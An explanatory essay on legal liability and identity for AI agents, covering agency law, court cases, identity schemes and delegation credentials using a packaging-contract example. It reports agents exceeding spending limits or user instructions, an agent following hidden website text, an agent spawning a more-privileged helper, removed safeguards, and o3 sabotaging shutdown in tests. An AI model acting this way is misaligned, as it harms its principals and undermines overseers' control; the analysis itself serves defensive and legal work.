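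If the supplier's website had contained hidden text telling visiting agents to choose the annual plan, the supplier would have caused the mistake itself and could hardly claim to have relied in good faith on the agent's authority. The Anthropic employee whom Claudius offered $10 an hour would also have had a weak claim, because the staff knew that the shopkeeper was an experiment.

If the supplier also used an AI agent to sell, section 14 would still allow a contract. But apparent authority depends on what the counterparty reasonably believed, and nobody at the supplier would have had any belief about this deal. A court would probably look at what the supplier's staff knew about the account and what messages its systems had received. Under section 15 of the Uniform Act, a business can receive an electronic record even if no individual is aware of it, so an automated notice of the $500 limit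 that no employee had seen might still count against the supplier.

The position is simpler if a warehouse manager set up the agent without telling the owner. The manager is then a human agent between the firm and the software, and a court can ask whether the manager had real or apparent authority to sign a year's contract. If not, the supplier may be able to recover its loss from the manager, because a person who contracts for someone else normally promises that they have permission to do so. The supplier loses this fallback when the software acts alone, because there is no such promise to enforce and the software has no assets.

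### Air Canada, Quoine and the UN model law

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled on a promise that nobody had authorised. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel, and argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal rejected that argument because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

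The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. It did not enforce a contract, although people often describe the case as a company having to keep its chatbot's promise. A similar claim in the packaging case could lead to an award between nothing and $24,000. For example, a supplier that could not enforce the contract but had spent $1,500 on cardboard because of it might claim the $1,500. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and a US court might be less willing to protect a business this way than a bereaved traveller.

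*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, involved programs on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut its system off from outside market prices, and the exchange ran short of orders. The system then began automatically selling some customers' holdings at whatever price was available. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for when the program lacked market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, some 250 times the market price, before anyone noticed. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

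Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. No human at B2C2 knew of the trades when they took place, so the court, by a majority of four to one, looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades occurred. It asked whether he had expected the fallback price to attract only buyers who were making a mistake, and had meant to profit from that. The majority found that he had not, so Quoine had breached its contract by reversing the trades. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

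Both approaches would probably uphold the packaging contract, because the price was normal and the supplier had not designed the annual plan to catch faulty agents. They could lead to different results for the two million boxes. Mance's test would help the firm, whereas under the majority's test it would matter what the supplier's staff had in mind when they set up the sales system. The majority's approach also suits AI agents less well than it suited B2C2's program. That program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so its programmer could work out in advance what it would offer, but nobody who sets up an AI agent can do that for every negotiation.

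The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) covers unexpected actions by automated systems in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party cannot rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

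The firm would have to meet both conditions. It would fail the second, because the supplier had no way of knowing that the firm did not expect the contract. The first may become harder to meet as reports of agents exceeding their instructions accumulate, because a business will find it harder to argue that it could not reasonably have expected its own agent to do so. If the agent had ordered two million boxes, the supplier should have known that the firm did not expect the order. The firm might still fail the first condition, however, if it had given the agent an unlimited signature account and no supervision.

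### The user's permission and the platform's permission

Some businesses do not want to deal with other people's AI agents. Amazon is suing Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a user's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to add an identifying string that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. Amazon filed the suit in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

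The case depended on whether the users' permission was enough when Amazon had refused its own. In March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon and barred the assistant from the store. Wu explains that the court relied on an earlier case in which a rival social network had needed permission from both Facebook and its users.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, lifted the ban. It held that the user, not Perplexity, was "accessing" Amazon's computers. The assistant ran in a browser on the user's own machine, and on the evidence before the court Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in a passage McCarthy quotes. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

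Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the assistant was "uniquely reckless". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court turned down Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place. The lawsuit continues in the district court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon has filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradict something the company told the Ninth Circuit. If Amazon can show that those servers do reach its store directly, the main reason for the August ruling may no longer apply.

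The ruling gives the packaging supplier some indirect help, because if an agent is its user's tool, the supplier can argue that the agent's signature is the firm's. But the Ninth Circuit was interpreting the word "whoever" in a criminal statute and limited its decision to access under that statute. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as a claim for harm.

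Users may also be at risk, because the court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A shopper could therefore authorise a purchase, owe Amazon for the goods and be in breach of Amazon's terms for using an agent to buy them. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog on which McCarthy writes, thinks websites need to be able to keep out hostile software, but worries that if every site's terms can create legal liability, people may break rules they never knew about. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of customers who use agents, though Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that it had done so to any user of the assistant.

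Wu thinks that where the software runs is a poor test, because many agents now run on their providers' computers. He would presume that a provider has its user's permission to enter a site while the agent is doing the user's task. The provider would lose that protection if it used the visit for its own purposes, such as a commercial project the user never asked for.

This is a sensible way to decide who is hacking, but it doesn't cover an agent that disobeys its user without benefiting its provider. The agent that bought a shirt after its user had told it not to buy was serving neither the user's wishes nor any aim of the provider's. Wu's presumption would probably protect the provider from a hacking claim, but it would not determine who pays for the shirt. Wu leaves that kind of question to contract and agency law.

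### When nobody can find a principal

All these rules require a person or a company that can be held liable. Suppose the packaging agent had given the name of a company that does not exist, paid a small deposit from a cryptocurrency wallet and had the first $2,000 of boxes sent to a rented warehouse. The supplier would still be owed most of the money and would have nobody to invoice.

The agent may have an owner who is hidden. Agency law can hold a hidden principal to a contract even if the counterparty had never heard of them, so the supplier's main problem is finding evidence. But the owner might come forward and cite the $500 limit. Apparent authority would not help the supplier much, because it depends on what the principal led the supplier to believe, and this principal had stayed hidden. The American Law Institute's rule is that hidden principals cannot rely on secret limits that would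 not have protected them if the supplier had known they existed. Without that rule, owners would benefit from hiding. However, courts have seldom had to apply it, and it was written for human agents.

The law is much less clear when there is no owner, such as when the owner has died or the company running the agent has dissolved. A human agent's authority generally ends once the agent learns of the principal's death. It is uncertain how this rule would apply to a program that keeps placing orders, or whether the dead owner's estate would have to pay for them. If there is no estate or successor either, there may be no contract. E-SIGN requires a person to whom the agent's action is attributable, the Uniform Act defines a transaction as something between two or more persons, and the UNCITRAL model law requires a user. Someone can ratify the contract only if they existed when the agent signed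 it and the agent was acting for them.

A human who signed for a non-existent company would normally be personally liable. If software signed instead, the supplier could keep the deposit, try to get its boxes back, or sue the developer or the company hosting the agent. A suit against either company would need a basis other than the contract, such as negligence or a defective product, because neither promised to buy any boxes. The Ninth Circuit left that sort of claim open in Perplexity's case, which, unlike this one, involved an identifiable user.

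A supplier can protect itself by requiring full payment before it ships. This protection is not available to people who never chose to deal with an agent, such as Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer whom an agent accused of prejudice in a blog post.

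## Why is it hard to say which AI acted?

Finding the person responsible for an AI agent usually starts with identifying the agent. If the packaging supplier knew which AI had signed the contract, it could ask who was running that AI. But a single task may involve several AI models, dozens of running copies and software from different companies, and people disagree about which of these is "the agent".

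Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A householder taps "Yes" when the Claude app offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The app's agent starts 17 copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult an analysis service built on another company's model, GPT-7. A cluster of cheap agents running on Qwen, an open-source Chinese model, examines the router and looks for other nearby access points. Amazon's Alexa, which manages the home's devices, coordinates with them and reports that the connection can be improved by 60%.

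Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door. They say the home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, and that this is a federal crime. The householder asks Claude to investigate. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, an AI-powered mapping service, and passed data to the others. An AI calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" then approved one of the connections. Nobody admits to running it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

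### How many AIs were there?

"The AI" could mean any of several things, and the story contains a different number of each. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. A running instance is one copy of the model working on one job. A conversation is an exchange with a user, which can continue even if the company changes the model behind it. A system combines a model with memory, instructions and tools. Several instances may also cooperate so closely that they seem to be one agent.

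| What counts as one agent | Count in the story |
|---|---|
| A set of weights | At least three: Claude 6.1, GPT-7 and Qwen-3-Mini |
| A running instance | More than 20, including 18 Claudes |
| A conversation with the user | Two: one with the Claude app and one with Alexa |
| A system with memory and tools | Four: the Claude app, Alexa, the GPT-7 service and MeshBoost |
| A cooperating group | One, or two if MeshBoost was pursuing its own ends |

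The choice of what to count as the agent affects the investigation. If the agent is the weights, the householder has asked the suspect to investigate itself, but if it is the conversation, the Claude that investigates is a new agent that had no part in the break-in. Counting each conversation as an agent also leaves out MeshBoost, which never dealt with the householder. Counting the whole group as one agent would mean blaming a Qwen that may only have measured signal strength.

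Some agents are designed so that their identity depends little on which model they run on. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Ada's software inserts a document called the Card, which sets out Ada's values and voice, into every session and retrieves memories of earlier ones. The developers could replace the model and still call the result Ada, but someone who identifies an agent by its model's weights would call it a different agent. If the packaging firm's agent worked like this and the firm changed the model before the first invoice arrived, people holding these two views would disagree about whether the agent that signed still existed.

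Philosophers have not settled the matter either. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI's character, lists six framings of an AI self, including the AI's weights, lineage and character. It also describes work by Beckmann and Butlin, who treat a change of model as the end of one "virtual instance" even if the conversation continues. They regard their evidence as preliminary.

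Asking the AI doesn't help much. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents a persona through standing instructions, then removed those instructions. Some agents carried on apparently as normal but, when asked who was speaking, gave the underlying model's default answer, "I'm Claude, an AI assistant". The name "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" is therefore weak evidence of who was acting, even if nobody was lying, and a fraudster could have typed it.

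### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs thin identity to hold humans responsible for what their AIs do, and thick identity to hold the AIs themselves responsible.

Thin identity works much like the rules that require banks to identify their customers. In one version of the story, someone removes GPT-7's safeguards and tells it to take over home networks. GPT-7 starts 15 Qwen agents, which involve an innocent Claude. Once investigators find the person who instructed GPT-7, they don't need to decide whether the Qwens were one agent or 15.

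In another version, nobody means any harm, but a MeshBoost AI gives a false assurance that the routers are open to the public. Investigators have to identify which AI made the mistake before they can ask whether MeshBoost or the householder was careless. Even people who have done nothing wrong may not cooperate, because anyone who makes or uses an AI risks being liable for it and so has a reason to keep its actions hard to trace.

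Arbel and colleagues argue for thick identity by comparing an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. Wal-Mart may be liable if it hired or supervised the employee badly, but the law also punishes the employee, who knows the plan and can abandon it without losing anything. An AI agent likewise makes many decisions that no human reviews, and its goals come from training, instructions and memory that nobody fully controls. It might choose another plan if causing harm would lose it money or computing power.

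This argument requires only that the AI behave as though it has goals and adjust its plans when the consequences change, not that it be conscious or fear punishment. An agent in the thick sense is therefore any collection of AIs that pursues a coherent set of goals, which might be a single conversation or thousands of copies.

### Anna and Betty

Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why the boundary between agents has to follow their goals. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But suppose both twins are happy as long as either one gets what she wants. Anna will confess to whatever Betty does, and give her own property to Betty so that no court can seize it. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and punish Betty for what she does, but treat them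 as one agent in the second case and punish both.

A penalty Betty never feels cannot deter her, but this is less convincing as proof that the law must know the twins' goals. Suppose Betty can make $1,000 by cheating, and a court fines each twin $1,500 every time either of them cheats. Betty ends up $500 worse off however she feels about Anna. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues mention a similar real case, in which a Brazilian court ordered both of two identical twins to pay child support because a DNA test could not show which was the father and neither would admit to it.

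Punishing both twins is unfair to the innocent one, and punishing too many AIs is at least wasteful. If a court shut down all 18 Claudes because of one, the householder would lose 17 that might have done nothing wrong. If it treated the weights as the agent, every other customer of Claude 6.1 would lose the service too. A boundary that is too wide can still deter wrongdoing, but any boundary has to include the wrongdoer to do so.

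The second version of the story also depends on an unusual kind of loyalty. If the twins pooled their money, fining Anna alone would deter them, since together they would gain $1,000 and lose $1,500. Anna's confession protects them only if she has nothing left to seize, or if she would accept any loss for Betty to succeed.

The twins also have no power over each other. If Anna held the key to Betty's room, blaming Anna would give her a reason to lock the door. The owner of an AI agent usually does have power over it, and can switch it off or restrict what it may sign.

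It is also unclear whether AI agents' goals are stable enough to tell one agent from another. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments. The model resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about their copies, but the new wording may only have changed how the models understood the task.

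Either way, a sentence in the instructions changed the behaviour. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reports that Douglas and colleagues also found that how a model's identity is described can influence its behaviour. An owner who wanted an agent to ignore penalties could try telling it that other copies would finish the job. The twins' loyalties are fixed in the story, but a court might find that an AI agent's loyalties had changed between the offence and the trial.

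### Six difficulties

Even if goals are the right boundary between one AI and another, that boundary can be hard to find. Arbel and colleagues list six difficulties, all of which could arise with the packaging agent.

The agent might start 17 copies of itself to compare suppliers, and one copy might sign the contract. It is unclear whether the group is one buyer or 18. Different models might also share the work. If GPT set a target price and Claude accepted the deal, counting each model as a separate agent would split a single decision in two. Over a year, the firm could also update the model, rewrite its instructions and replace its memory until nothing was left of the agent that opened the account. Philosophers call this the problem of the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one.

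Some agents exist for only a few minutes. The Qwen agents no longer existed long before the FBI arrived, so there was nothing left to penalise. The threat of a penalty could have deterred them only if they had expected the penalty to damage a goal that would outlast them.

If the firm copied its agent, it could copy the model alone, the model with its instructions, or the entire negotiation with the supplier. In the last case, two agents would have the same record of agreeing to pay, and neither would have a better claim to be the original.

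Finally, an agent's behaviour may not show whether it misread the $500 limit or ignored it, and nobody can yet reliably infer its goals from its weights.

These difficulties matter much less for thin identity. If the packaging firm ran all 18 copies, any of them could be traced to the firm, whatever their goals. Rapid deletion is the main exception, because deleting an agent may also remove the evidence of who ran it. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues propose avoiding the counting problem by having AIs act through A-corps, whose managers would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had similar goals.

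### Is it enough to find the humans?

The law professor Jack Balkin offers a simpler approach in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), which argues that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings when AI causes harm or produces something valuable. Arbel and colleagues quote him as a leading opponent, but they leave out his qualification, "at least at this early point in history", which makes his position seem less provisional than it was.

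Balkin expected it to be hard to allocate responsibility. Owners, operators, retailers, designers and programmers might all have contributed to an AI's behaviour, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen the particular harm. Making them liable without fault would avoid that problem but might discourage innovation. He also expected people to take credit for whatever their AI did well and to call its failures unpredictable. The packaging firm would do this if it kept every cheap order and disowned the one expensive contract.

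Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, take a firmer line, calling human beings "always the real parties in interest". They would hold the people who design, supply and use AI to objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Where a law depends on intention, courts would presume that the AI program intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Someone who used an AI agent to make a contract could not object that they didn't know what it was doing. If one company trained a model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each would have duties that reflected its role.

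Under this approach, a court hearing the home-network case would ask whether the householder, the AI developers and MeshBoost had taken reasonable care. It would need thin identity to find out whose software did what, but it wouldn't have to decide how many agents the 18 Claudes were. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It would let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, and argues that attributing that conduct to humans serves the practical purposes that personhood is meant to serve.

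The two views agree on the packaging contract, because the firm is easy to find and could have restricted the agent's signature account. They also agree on the person who removed GPT-7's safeguards. They disagree about cases where an agent causes harm even though everyone involved took reasonable care. Under an ordinary negligence rule, nobody would pay, and the agent would have no reason to behave differently next time. Arbel and colleagues argue that making a human pay would not deter harm that the human had no practical way to prevent.

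That goes too far, because a person who cannot make an agent safer can still use it less. Ayres and Balkin include the choice to use AI at all among the things the law should regulate. Liability without fault would affect that choice, although it might also discourage useful agents, as Balkin warned. The Wal-Mart comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the owner of an AI agent can often pause it, test copies of it or rewrite its instructions, which an employer cannot do with employees. Arbel and colleagues fairly reply that checking every decision would cancel the benefit of delegating it.

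The other dividing case is an agent with no owner a court can reach. If the agent holds money and pays for its own computing, a court that could seize the money would have some power over it. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on why this situation is new. For two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that role.

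Rajagopalan argues that enforcement matters more than status, and does not conclude that these agents should be legal persons. Ayres and Balkin would make whoever hosts an AI program liable if it creates foreseeable risks. This is a partial answer, because an ownerless agent on rented servers still has a host. The human-only view no longer works when the host is also beyond reach or had no reason to suspect anything. Such cases are probably rare today but would become more common if many agents began to support themselves.

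### What an identifier for an instance settles

Proposals to give each instance its own identifier largely come from Chan and colleagues, who developed a suggestion from two earlier papers. Each identifier covers roughly one chat session, with one part shared by every instance of the same system and another unique to the instance.

They also have rules for copies. A saved chat keeps its identifier when the user reopens it. If the user asks for a second answer and continues from both, the two branches get separate identifiers, each linked to their common ancestor. An instance made by combining two others gets a new identifier linked to both. The rules don't specify which branch is the "real" agent, and nobody needs to know that to trace an action to a person.

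In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user's agent makes scam phone calls through helpers that run on several companies' systems. The telephone company records each helper's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might be able to do this anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the identifiers might only save time. The identifiers could be more useful for stopping a malfunctioning agent. A website that cancels the agent's access token only blocks it from that site, but several sites reporting the same identifier could alert the company running the agent.

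An identifier on build 3847.20b could have shown whether it came from the householder's app or from MeshBoost. If the company running it also knew its customer, investigators would have had a person to question. The identifier would not have shown whether the 18 Claudes shared a goal, and Arbel and colleagues consider the scheme a solution only to thin identity.

The links are also easy to break. A user can paste an old chat into a new instance, and the new instance then appears to have no ancestor. No company issues identifiers when someone runs an open-source model on their own computer, as the operator of the Qwen agents may have done. A stolen identifier could also cast suspicion on an innocent user, so Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence. They recommend limited trials of identifiers, mainly for agents that move money or contact people,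 and would still let agents without identifiers use services.

Later schemes do not always give each instance its own identifier. *AICID* (2026) proposes identifiers for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record contains the agent's name, its base model and version, and the human operator linked to it. This suits a journal, which needs to know whom to contact about a paper months later, when the original session may no longer exist. But somebody has to decide whether an agent like Ada keeps its identifier when its model changes.

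Even an identifier for a single session may be too broad. Suppose the packaging agent, PA-7, reads a hidden message on the supplier's website at 2:14, starts following its instructions, and signs the contract at 2:15. The agent's identifier stays the same throughout. Chan and colleagues suggest that future identifiers could refer to an instance during a particular period, but investigators would still need the session's logs to find out when the agent started following the message.

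## What does a credential for an AI agent prove?

A credential can include the $500 limit, which an identifier such as PA-7 leaves out, in a form the supplier's software can check before accepting an order.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that lets an outsider verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. Websites already use most of the technology to let people log in and to connect one online service to another.

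The system depends on digital signatures. A signer has two linked keys, which are very long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a document, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The check fails if someone has changed even one character. A valid signature is strong evidence that the holder of the private key signed exactly this document, but the document can still contain a false statement.

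### One order from start to finish

The firm's owner first logs in with an identity provider, a service that confirms people's logins to other websites. The provider issues a token with details of who logged in. The owner then registers the agent, and the provider issues a second token with the agent's identifier and perhaps a description of what it can do.

Finally, the owner signs a delegation token, which contains the permission and a hash of each of the other two tokens. A hash is a short code calculated from a document's contents, and any change to the document changes the code. The hashes prevent anyone from attaching the owner's permission to a different agent.

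In plain form, the firm's delegation token might contain the following:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Given by | The packaging firm's owner (hash of the owner's token) |
| Given to | Agent PA-7 (hash of the agent's token, and its public key) |
| Permission | Order packaging on the firm's account |
| Limit per order | $500, counting every payment the order commits the firm to |
| Total limit | $2,000 a month |
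| Valid | Monday 9:00 to Friday 17:00 |
| Passing it on | Allowed, within these limits |
| Revocation | Web address where the supplier can check that the permission still stands |
| Records | Web address where the supplier can report what the agent did |
| Signature | The owner's |

On Tuesday the agent tries to buy 900 boxes for $450. It sends the supplier the tokens along with proof that it holds PA-7's private key. The agent's software produces this proof by signing a number it will never use again, together with details of the request such as the web address and the time. A thief who copied the tokens from a log could not make a new signature without the key, and the supplier would reject a copy of the whole request because it had already received that number.

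The supplier's software then runs its checks. The table compares the order for boxes with the 12-month contract at $2,000 a month.

| Check | 900 boxes for $450 | 12-month contract |
|---|---|---|
| Did the owner sign the delegation? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the visitor hold PA-7's key? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the delegation in date and still in force? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the order for packaging? | Yes | Yes |
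| Is the whole commitment within $500? | Yes ($450) | No ($24,000) |
| Result | Accept | Refuse |

The contract fails only the check on its value. A supplier that checked the agent's identity but not its spending limit would have accepted the contract.

The wording of the limit also settles the unclear case of the $400-a-month contract. The limit applies to the whole commitment, so the supplier's software would reject the contract. If the limit were worded "$500 an order", one supplier's software might accept the contract and another's might reject it.

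Both sides keep a record of the order and the permission behind it. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), the user's authorisation in Google's payment protocol for agents is a signed "mandate" that includes a hash of the transaction's contents, and the protocol returns a receipt. If the supplier later tried to charge $490 for the $450 order, the hash would not match, even though $490 is also within the limit. Visa's protocol has the narrower purpose of authenticating agents to merchants.

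After a refusal, the agent could ask the owner for permission. One existing standard lets it send a request to the identity provider, which sends a prompt to the owner's phone. This works well for a few unusual orders. But NIST warns that people who get too many prompts start approving them without reading them, and that attackers already exploit this by flooding users with login notifications. An owner who has approved 30 orders of $450 this way may well approve the $24,000 contract without reading it too. South and colleagues would therefore use automatic rules for routine cases and reserve prompts for rare or sensitive ones.

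### Turning an instruction into a rule

Someone has to convert an instruction such as "spend no more than $500 an order" into the credential's fields. South and colleagues argue that plain language is too unreliable to control an agent by itself, because a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. Ordinary software can enforce a structured rule, such as a list of folders the agent may open, without having to interpret it.

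However, structured rules are hard to write. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could draft them from the user's plain instructions, and the user could then correct and approve them. In their example, a user asks for access to the folders about "projectAlpha" but not to financial folders, and the model lists what the agent may and may not open.

The model could make the same mistake as the agent and turn "$500 an order" into a limit on each payment, which would allow the contract at $400 a month. The owner would have to notice this in the draft, and might not if they had never thought about annual contracts. It would help if the drafting software showed borderline cases, such as a year's supply at $400 a month, for the owner to allow or reject.

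The firm can also enforce the limit on its own side, which helps when a supplier doesn't check the agent's credentials. *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), describes "token vaults" that hold passwords and keys so that the agent never has them. The agent sends each request to the vault, which either carries it out or issues a permission for that one use. If the firm had kept its signature account behind a vault that blocked commitments above $500, the agent could not have signed the $24,000 contract with any supplier. The vault could also block any contract whose cost it couldn't determine.

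Such a control works only if the agent cannot get around it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Otsuka and colleagues point out that once an agent logs in to an MCP server, it can use every tool on that server without a separate check for each. If the firm put its price search and signature account on the same server, an agent meant only to compare prices could also sign contracts.

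### OAuth, SPIFFE and verifiable credentials

The tokens in the packaging example build on OAuth, a standard for giving one online service limited access to another. A traveller can use it to let a calendar app read bookings from an airline's website without giving the app the airline password. The access continues when the traveller is offline, so OAuth also suits an agent that works overnight.

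OAuth was not designed for agents, and firms often adapt it badly. If an agent reuses its owner's token, the supplier's records show that the owner placed the order. A newer type of token names the user and the agent in separate fields, so the supplier can tell that PA-7 placed the order for the owner. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth works well when a user delegates to one agent, but not when a chain of agents pass work to each other.

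SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) identifies running programs. Before it issues an identity, the system checks details such as which user account the program runs under and which software package it came from, so another program on the same computer can't get PA-7's identity just by asking for it. The payments company Block already uses SPIFFE together with OAuth. But SPIFFE identifies only the software and the machine it runs on, so the supplier would still not know what the agent may buy.

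A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder can show to anyone, like a degree certificate. The supplier can check the signature without contacting a central login service, and the agent can reveal only the facts a transaction needs. South and colleagues think that this could protect privacy better but that OAuth has better-tested methods for renewing and cancelling permissions. They expect many organisations to combine the two.

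Verifiable credentials often refer to their holder by a decentralised identifier. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* explains that the holder creates this identifier from a public key and can prove control of it by signing with the matching private key. Nobody else has to issue the identifier, which suits agents that copy themselves or exist for only a few minutes, but also lets a fraudster create a thousand identifiers at almost no cost.

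| Building block | What it can prove to the supplier | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token | An account holder approved certain access | That the visitor is the intended agent, unless the token requires proof of a key |
| SPIFFE identity | The visitor is a registered program in an expected place | What the program may buy, or which AI model it uses |
| Verifiable credential | A particular issuer signed these statements, and nobody has changed them | That the statements are true |
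| Decentralised identifier | The visitor controls a particular key | Who the visitor is |

The value of a credential depends on who signed it. For example, agents that use Google's A2A protocol can publish an "Agent Card" listing their name and skills. The operator may sign the card, but Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party confirms what is on it. A signed card with the packaging firm's name would be worth little unless the supplier knew the signing key belonged to the firm. The agent has a similar problem with the supplier, since a fake shop can also send it a signed message.

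### Passing authority to another agent

If PA-7 gives part of its job to a helper, the helper should never receive more authority than PA-7 has. Engineers call this rule scope attenuation. PA-7 could sign a credential that lets a helper spend $200 on tape until six o'clock, but it could not let the helper spend $600 or buy furniture.

The supplier enforces the rule by checking every credential in the chain and applying the tightest limit. Suppose the firm sets a limit of $500 for PA-7, PA-7 sets a limit of $200 for its helper, and the helper sets a limit of $1,000 for a third agent. The third agent can spend only $200. The same rule would have stopped the Gemini agent that was confined to planning but started another agent that could change files.

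However, limits on each helper do not cap their total spending, so 48 helpers could all follow this rule and still spend $24,000. The packaging firm's credential prevents this with a $2,000 monthly limit on total spending, but only if something tracks spending across all the helpers and suppliers.

*Provable Authority* proposes a protocol that does this. It checks each agent against the same record of authority that the organisation uses for its human staff. Each permission covers one transaction, and before issuing it, the protocol reserves the money against both the per-transaction limit and the total limit. It must check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, if $600 were left for the month and two helpers each asked for $500 at the same moment, both checks might find $600 available and both orders would be approved. With a single step, the first order leaves $100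 and the second fails.

This kind of counting makes every order depend on a central record. If the record is unavailable, the agents can't buy anything, even from a supplier that could have checked a signed credential by itself.

Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace an agent's authority back to a human. The most relevant draft was at an early stage, and its section on security considerations still read "TODO Security". Services also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions. If the firm permits PA-7 to buy "packaging" and PA-7 permits its helper to buy "warehouse supplies", software cannot easily tell whether the helper's permission is wider than PA-7's. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens, still in development, that would carry the details of an authorisation down a chain and help to narrow it at each step.

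Otsuka and colleagues regard the gap as structural and argue that more engineering alone will not close it. That seems too pessimistic about the chain itself. Web browsers already check chains of signed certificates on secure pages, and the parts still missing for agents are mostly a common format and an agreed list of permissions. Agreeing on these may take years, but it doesn't require a discovery about AI. No token format will solve the harder problem of deciding which of several principals should pay when a long chain goes wrong.

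### Withdrawing a credential

Suppose the owner discovers on Tuesday that the agent is placing strange orders. The credential is valid until Friday, so the owner has to revoke it, and the suppliers have to learn that it has been revoked.

If a supplier checks for revocations once an hour, an agent could keep buying for up to an hour after its credential is revoked. At one $450 order a minute, it could spend $27,000 in that time. The monthly limit of $2,000 would stop it after four orders, so a total limit is useful even when revocation works.

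The firm could shorten the gap by issuing credentials that last ten minutes and renewing them for as long as the agent behaves. Or the identity provider could notify suppliers as soon as the owner revokes a credential. Otsuka and colleagues describe a standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, for sending these notices to services that subscribe. If suppliers check every link in a chain, revoking PA-7's credential also stops its helpers.

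Revocation can't cancel a contract the agent has already signed, and it depends on somebody noticing the problem. In the original example, the owner learned of the contract from the first invoice, so even an instant revocation would have come too late. Many firms might be just as slow. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which organisations reported 82% confidence that they could govern their agents but actively monitored or secured an average of only 47.1% of them.

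### NIST's project and the state of the standards

Few organisations have a system like the one in the packaging example. In the Gravitee survey, 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are fixed codes that give any program that has them access to a service. A supplier that receives a shared key can't tell which agent sent it, and an owner who cancels the key cuts off every agent that uses it.

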